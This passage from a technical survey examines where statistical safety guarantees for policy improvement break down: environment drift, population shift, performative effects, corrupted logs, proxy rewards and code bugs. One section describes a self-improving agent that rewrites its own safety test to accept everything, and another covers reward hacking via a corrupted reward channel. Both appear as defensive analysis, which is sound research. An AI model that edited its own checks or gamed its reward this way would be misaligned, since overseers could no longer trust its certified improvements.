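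Their experiment shows how many useful changes a strict test can reject. They generated 288 changes to the harness of an agent that writes data-analysis programs, and tested each on 48 tasks. Only two passed. On separate tasks with repeated runs, 95 of the 288 appeared to meet the target, though with considerable uncertainty. One rejected change had an estimated $L$ of 0.146, nearly three times the required 0.05, but its lower bound was 0.038. Further runs on the separate tasks showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that its overall gain on them was at least 0.056.

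## Where the assumptions fail

An error budget limits false acceptances caused by unlucky samples. Every guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data, the environment and the software. If one of these assumptions is false, the estimated performance can have a *bias*, an error that doesn't shrink as the user records more runs.

Suppose a candidate falls short of the standard by $g$, a false premise raises its estimated performance by $b$, and returns have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the average of $n$ returns is normally distributed, a test at the 5 per cent level passes the candidate with probability

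$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(b-g)\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $x$. With $g = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and no bias, this is 3 per cent for 100 runs and about 0.01 per cent for 10,000. With a bias of 0.02, it is 7 per cent for 100 runs, 64 per cent for 10,000 and almost 100 per cent for 100,000. Once the bias exceeds the shortfall, more data makes a false acceptance more likely.

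More runs narrow the margins, improve approximations such as the t-test and eventually reveal rare failures. But they don't show the effects of actions the baseline never takes, or correct most of the problems below.

### Environments that drift

All these methods use past data to predict future performance, so they need the rules that produce states and rewards to stay the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if those rules change, and add that advertising companies commonly retrain their policies every day to limit the problem. Daily retraining is hard to combine with a limit on the total probability of error across all future tests. Under the decreasing schedule of Wu and colleagues, with a total of 0.05, the test on day 365 is allowed an error probability of only about 0.0000004, and it would have to rely on recent data.

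Pooling old data can hide a trend. Suppose a candidate's gain over the baseline fell steadily over the year covered by the logs, from 0.03 at the start to −0.01 at the end. The average gain is 0.01, so with enough data the candidate passes the test even though it is already worse than the baseline.

If the environment can change in any way at any time, past data reveal nothing about future performance. A remedy therefore has to assume some limit on the change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, first consider a limit on how much the environment's rules can change between runs. If the probabilities of the next state change by at most $\varepsilon_P$ in total for any state and action, and the average rewards stay the same, a policy's performance can change per run by up to

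$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P .$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, the limit is 3.8 per run. Performance can only lie between −20 and 20, so after 11 runs the total limit exceeds that whole range and no longer rules anything out.

"Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs" presents SPIN, a method that assumes each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time. SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate how well the candidate would have performed in each past run, then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to a future run. To measure the forecast's uncertainty, it repeatedly takes the gaps between the estimates and the curve, flips their signs at random, adds them back to the curve and fits a new one. SPIN adopts the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast is above the upper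 bound on the current policy's forecast.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated shop whose customers' interests changed with the seasons. The starting policy was nearly optimal at first, and the permitted error was 5 per cent. The table shows how often each method did worse than the starting policy, averaged over 1,000 settings of its tuning parameters.

| Speed of change | Safety test that ignores change | SPIN | SPIN without its safety test |
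|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test failed most often when change was slow, so users can't ignore gradual drift. Slow change left the margins narrow even though the estimates were out of date, while fast change made the estimates vary more, which widened the margins and led the test to approve fewer policies. SPIN also improved performance more than the ordinary test did whenever there was any change, but less when there was none.

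SPIN slightly exceeded its 5 per cent limit at the two higher speeds, and its theory guarantees the stated confidence only as the number of runs approaches infinity. It also assumes that changes come from outside the system and happen without sudden jumps. A robot that breaks an arm or receives new sensors would violate this assumption. A longer record helps SPIN only if the chosen type of curve can follow the true trend. In a second simulation, of a diabetes patient whose response to insulin varied, the trend did not exactly fit the chosen type of curve, but the failure rate still stayed near 5 per cent.

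### Changes in the population

A policy can also be applied to people who differ from those in the data. Seldonian algorithms require new cases to come from the same distribution as the data, although Chittepu and colleagues point out that the distribution doesn't have to be known.

Suppose a university limits the gap between men's and women's false negative rates to 10 percentage points. Its classifier wrongly rejects 12 per cent of good male applicants, 10 per cent of good female applicants from private schools and 30 per cent of good female applicants from state schools. In the data, a fifth of the good female applicants come from state schools, so the rate for women is 14 per cent and the gap is 2 points. If that share later rises to 70 per cent, the rate for women becomes 24 per cent and the gap becomes 12 points, which breaks the limit even though the classifier's error rate for each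 kind of applicant is unchanged.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere et al., 2022) extends Seldonian algorithms to this problem with a method called Shifty. The user states how far the groups' shares may move, and the classifier must pass the safety test for every mixture in that range. In the example, the classifier could pass if the range stopped at 50 per cent state-school applicants, where the gap is 8 points, but not if it extended to 70 per cent. On real records of entrance exams and later university success, a version of Shifty based on the t-test returned models that stayed fair after such a shift, while existing methods did not.

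Shifty assumes that only the groups' shares change. If state schools improve their teaching, or start preparing pupils for a different exam, the classifier's error rate for their pupils can change too. The user also has to guess the range of future shares. Data on last year's applicants can make the estimated error rate for each group more precise, but can't show how many people from each group will apply next year. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness by how little a model's predictions change when the mixture of groups changes. Like Shifty's, its guarantees cover a range of mixtures without requiring the user to know which one will occur.

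A more general allowance uses the *total variation distance* between the test cases and the cases met in use. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), a paper on testing hypotheses before a language-model agent commits to them, shows that a distance of $\rho$ adds at most $\rho$ to a certified risk. If $\rho = 0.03$, an error rate certified at 2 per cent could be as high as 5 per cent in use.

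The same distance can cause a larger error in a certificate of improvement. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two versions' scores lies between −1 and 1, so a distance of $\rho$ can change the average gain by up to $2\rho$. A distance of 0.01 can cancel a certified gain of 0.02. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the accumulated drift in users' tasks from the total improvement they guarantee over a series of changes. Anyone relying on this guarantee still needs an upper limit on that drift, which the original test data can't provide.

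### Policies that change their own environment

Users or competitors may respond to the new policy even if nothing else changes. Prinster and colleagues account for the change in the system's own actions, using the known probability of each action under each candidate policy. They add in a footnote that this change is the only difference between past and future data if the environment is stationary.

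Suppose a website can show a pushy advertisement or an ordinary one. Visitors learn to ignore pushy advertisements, so the click rate on them is $0.10 - 0.08q$, where $q$ is the share of visits on which the site shows one. The click rate on ordinary advertisements is always 0.05. The baseline has $q = 0.1$, which gives a click rate of 0.092 on pushy advertisements and 0.0542 overall. From these data, a policy that always shows pushy advertisements appears to get 0.092 clicks per visit. With a large enough sample, the safety test would certify this policy, even though its click rate falls to 0.02 once the site adopts it.

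Retraining on the new data doesn't solve the problem. With the click rate on pushy advertisements at 0.02, the best policy appears to be never to show them. Visitors then start to notice pushy advertisements again, the click rate returns to 0.10, and the next update reverses the policy.

*Performative reinforcement learning* studies environments of this kind, in which the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend on the policy. A *performatively stable* policy is one that retraining on its own data would not change. In the example, the stable policy has $q = 0.625$, where both kinds of advertisement earn 0.05, so it earns less than the baseline did. The best policy, allowing for visitors' responses, has $q \approx 0.31$ and earns 0.058. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier work in the field had aimed only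 for stable policies, and tries to find the best policy instead. It also notes that most reinforcement learning research ignores the policy's effect on its environment.

Sengupta quotes a condition, proved by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, under which repeated retraining settles down. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can shift per unit change in the policy, $m$ the smallest curvature of the loss that the system minimises, and $\beta$ a limit on how fast the slope of that loss can change. Retraining converges to a stable policy if

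$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\beta} .$$

In the advertising example, the measured click rate is a linear function of the policy, so the curvature is zero and the condition fails no matter how weakly visitors respond. Sengupta also points out that a false assumption only invalidates the proof of a guarantee. The guarantee may still hold, but the user no longer has grounds to rely on it.

Smaller changes often help. If the website moved from $q = 0.1$ to 0.2, it would expect 0.0584 clicks per visit and get 0.0568, which is still better than the baseline. It could then measure again before the next step. This works only if visitors respond gradually, and quickly enough for the response to appear in the next measurement. A trial on 1 per cent of visitors may miss a competitor that reacts only when the policy covers the whole site.

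Some effects of a policy build up slowly. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards for both. If each day of running lowers them by 5 per cent, running still earns 25 per cent more than walking on any given day. Over 100 days, however, a robot that always runs earns about 199, while one that always walks earns 800. SPIN would treat the wear as a trend that the robot's actions don't affect, and would continue to choose running.

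The records can also mislead a method that looks for trends. If the robot mostly ran and its motors were wearing out, the estimated reward for walking falls over time too. Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, therefore estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past run, and how that amount would have changed if the robot had been following the new policy all along. It uses these estimates to forecast future performance. In simulations based on real applications, OPEN often did much better than earlier methods. It assumes that the way the environment changes is fixed, and that a policy's past performance is enough to predict the next change. Its forecast is an estimate, so a safety test would still need a bound around it.

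A Seldonian algorithm can limit later effects directly if the records contain them. *ELF*, the method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), learns from historical data how a classifier's predictions affected people later, and gives a high-confidence guarantee about that effect. A bank with records of applicants' finances two years after its loan decisions could use ELF to limit the harm to those finances, as long as the link between decisions and later outcomes stays the same.

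This problem is especially strong in systems that improve themselves, because each accepted version produces the data for the next. Cai and colleagues require fresh reference data after every adoption because their test separates the tasks the current agent fails from those it solves, and a new agent fails and solves different ones. Sengupta cites findings that models trained only on their own output gradually lose rare cases, and that adding new data to the original real data, instead of replacing it, keeps the error bounded.

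### Errors in the records

Confidence bounds assume that the recorded states, actions and rewards are what really happened. In medicine this is often doubtful. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, mention a study of sepsis treatment whose data came from doctors' handwritten notes, where an entry might have the wrong drug or the wrong patient's name. They found that one corrupted record can void the guarantees of several Seldonian methods. Most accidental errors would do less harm than this worst case, but a user who promises 95 per cent confidence has to allow for the bad cases.

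To guard against corrupted records, Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm called Panacea, which limits how much weight any one record can have. It keeps the error probability within $\delta$ as long as the user knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. They tested it on a gridworld and a diabetes simulator. The protection is likely to reduce statistical power, since a tighter limit on the weights also lowers the estimates for good policies.

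Collecting more data helps if the number of bad records stays fixed, because they become a smaller share of the total, but not if a faulty sensor spoils the same share of every batch. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers corrupted data in an environment that also responds to the policy.

Importance sampling also needs the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. Chandak and colleagues warn in their work on SPIN that estimating these probabilities from data can bias the safety test and cause more errors than the user allowed. Small mistakes multiply over a run. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.25 and the user estimates 0.20, each use of that action multiplies the weight by an extra factor of 1.25, so after ten uses the weight is 9.3 times too large.

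A larger sample improves the estimated probabilities only if the records contain everything that influenced the choice. Suppose a drug has no effect. Half the patients are robust and recover 80 per cent of the time, and the other half are frail and recover 40 per cent of the time. Doctors can see the difference but don't record it, and they give the drug to 80 per cent of robust patients and 20 per cent of frail ones. Overall, 60 per cent of patients recover, compared with 72 per cent of those who received the drug. Off-policy evaluation therefore predicts a recovery rate of 72 per cent if everyone receives the drug, when the true figure is 60. With enough patients, the lower bound rises above 60 towards 72, and the test accepts a change that has no benefit.

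Software can avoid this problem by recording the probability of each action when it acts. Doctors could choose at random, with known probabilities, between treatments they consider equally good. Both methods depend on the recorded choice being carried out and the log surviving intact.

Rewards can also be systematically wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers systems whose observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one. For example, a cleaning robot that judges a room by its camera might record a high reward whenever something blocks the lens. More images from the same camera would repeat the error. The paper finds it safer to learn what is valuable from stories, or from a supervisor's ratings of some situations, than from the observed reward alone. These sources provide information about a situation from outside it, but they help only if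 they don't share the same error.

### A higher score and a worse result

A certificate can be correct about the score and still lead to a bad decision if the score measures the wrong thing. Suppose a company wants more sales but rewards its software for clicks. Under the baseline policy, 100,000 visits produce 430 clicks, and 10 per cent of those clicks lead to a purchase, giving 43 purchases. A new policy makes misleading promises and gets 500 clicks from the same number of visits, but only 6 per cent lead to a purchase, giving 30. With enough visits, a safety test will certify the 16 per cent rise in clicks, even though purchases fall by 30 per cent. Collecting more data would only strengthen the evidence that clicks rose.

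The company could also measure purchases and require that they don't fall, but purchases are rarer than clicks, so this test needs more data. If a good policy raised both by the same proportion, certifying the rise in purchases would take about ten times as many visits as certifying the rise in clicks. The second test also covers only the measure that the company thought to add, so it could miss refunds rising faster than purchases.

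Technical choices can also make the tested score differ from the intended one. Researchers sometimes clip extreme values to make an average less noisy, but Wu and colleagues point out that this can change the average's sign. Suppose a new version gains 0.1 on nine tasks in ten and loses 1.0 on the tenth. The average change is −0.01. If the test clips changes to between −0.5 and 0.5, the average becomes +0.04, and the system adopts the new version even though it is worse on average. Wu and colleagues therefore advise reporting the original differences alongside the transformed ones.

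A score that covers only part of the work can also mislead. If a test used only the tasks an agent had failed, gains on those tasks could hide larger losses on the tasks it had solved, so Cai and colleagues measure both.

The problem is harder when the score comes from a learned model, like the cost model in HC-RLHF, because training searches for answers that the model scores highly. Sengupta cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that the gap between a learned reward and the reward it approximates grows with the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so quadrupling the divergence doubles the gap. Limiting the size of each update slows this growth, but many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started. Having people judge a random sample of the results avoids this problem only if they can recognise bad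 results.

### Systems that can change their own test

An error budget works only if every test stays within its allowed error probability. A system that can edit its own test can violate this condition.

An agent might propose a new version of its code that solves more tasks but also replaces the safety test with one that accepts everything. The old test compares how many tasks each version solves, so the new version may pass, and the certificate of improvement may be correct. Every proposal would then pass from the next round on. The task results don't measure the new test's error rate, and checking the new test with itself wouldn't help, because it accepts everything.

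Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that computes certificates and the record of the error budget in a *protected verification layer*, which candidates can't bypass or rewrite. Any change to this layer, or to the score, needs a separate argument that the new test is valid, and the new test must account for the error probability that earlier tests have used. The guarantee that performance never falls applies only to one fixed score, so a system that switches its score from accuracy to speed may lose accuracy it gained earlier.

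A new test's error rate would be hard to establish by experiment. With a total error budget of 0.05, the tenth test may err with probability at most 0.00045. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new test meets this limit, the user would have to run it on about 6,600 useless candidates without one false acceptance. Those candidates would also have to resemble the ones the system will produce later. It is usually more practical to prove a bound on the error rate, and for a betting test the proof takes only a few lines.

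The budget records need protection even from accidents. If the program restarts after every test and counts from one again, each test uses the first allowance of 0.025. Over 40 independent tests of useless changes, the chance of at least one false acceptance could reach 64 per cent instead of 5. Wu and colleagues require the system to reserve each allowance in permanent storage before it reads any test results, so that a restart can't reset the count.

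Sengupta's system is an example of a partial boundary. The agent writes its own tests from the description of a software fault, but it may guide its repairs only with tests that the faulty code fails. A separate set of tests, which never guides the search, measures the final result. A badly written test can therefore waste effort or lead to a poor repair, but it can't raise the reported score.

All of this assumes that the boundary holds. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends giving the agent as few permissions as possible, making them expire, and isolating it from other systems. An agent that builds a new tool should not automatically get permission to use it. The paper also recommends independent controls on learning, permissions and consequential actions, and repeated checks because the evaluator itself may drift. Restoring an earlier version undoes only what the recovery system covers.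 It can't reverse a payment or recall an email, so such actions need separate authorisation or spending limits. These are ordinary computer security measures. The statistical theorem doesn't give the probability that they will fail, and more test data can't protect a test that the system can rewrite.

### Code that differs from the theorem

A proof applies to a program only if the program follows the procedure in the proof, and practical versions often deliberately depart from it. The bounds for importance sampling assume independent values, but the shared divisor in weighted importance sampling makes each value depend on every trajectory. Ozisik and Thomas note that safety tests are still more likely to use the weighted version because it works better in practice and needs less data. SPIN, like Daedalus2, reuses its test data from one round to the next to obtain narrower margins. Chandak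 and colleagues found in their simulations that the error from this reuse was negligible compared with the error from ignoring drift, but this finding does not bound the error.

Small changes in how people run a test can also make false acceptances more likely. Suppose a candidate fails at the 5 per cent level, and the user then doubles the sample and applies the same test again. If the average is normally distributed and the candidate exactly matches the standard, the chance of a false acceptance rises to about 8 per cent. The betting test permits repeated checks only if the user fixes the betting fractions in advance. Wu and colleagues warn against running several fractions and keeping whichever made the most money.

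Published formulas can also be wrong, as is the printed error limit for repeated runs of High Confidence Policy Improvement. The program must also install the same version that it tested. If an automatic update changes a software library between the test and the adoption, the certificate does not apply to the adopted system. Wu and colleagues suggest detecting such changes by comparing *hashes*, short codes computed from the files.

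Collecting more data does not fix a reversed sign or a wrong constant in the program. To look for such faults, a user can run the complete program on simulated problems where no change can beat the baseline, and count how often it adopts a change. If it adopts none in 59 independent trials, the user can conclude at 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on those problems is below 5 per cent.

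This check assumes that the simulation runs the same code and produces the same kinds of data as real use. It would probably expose a reversed sign in the confidence bound, but it would miss a bug that makes the live website credit clicks to the wrong visitors, because the simulator generates its own clicks.
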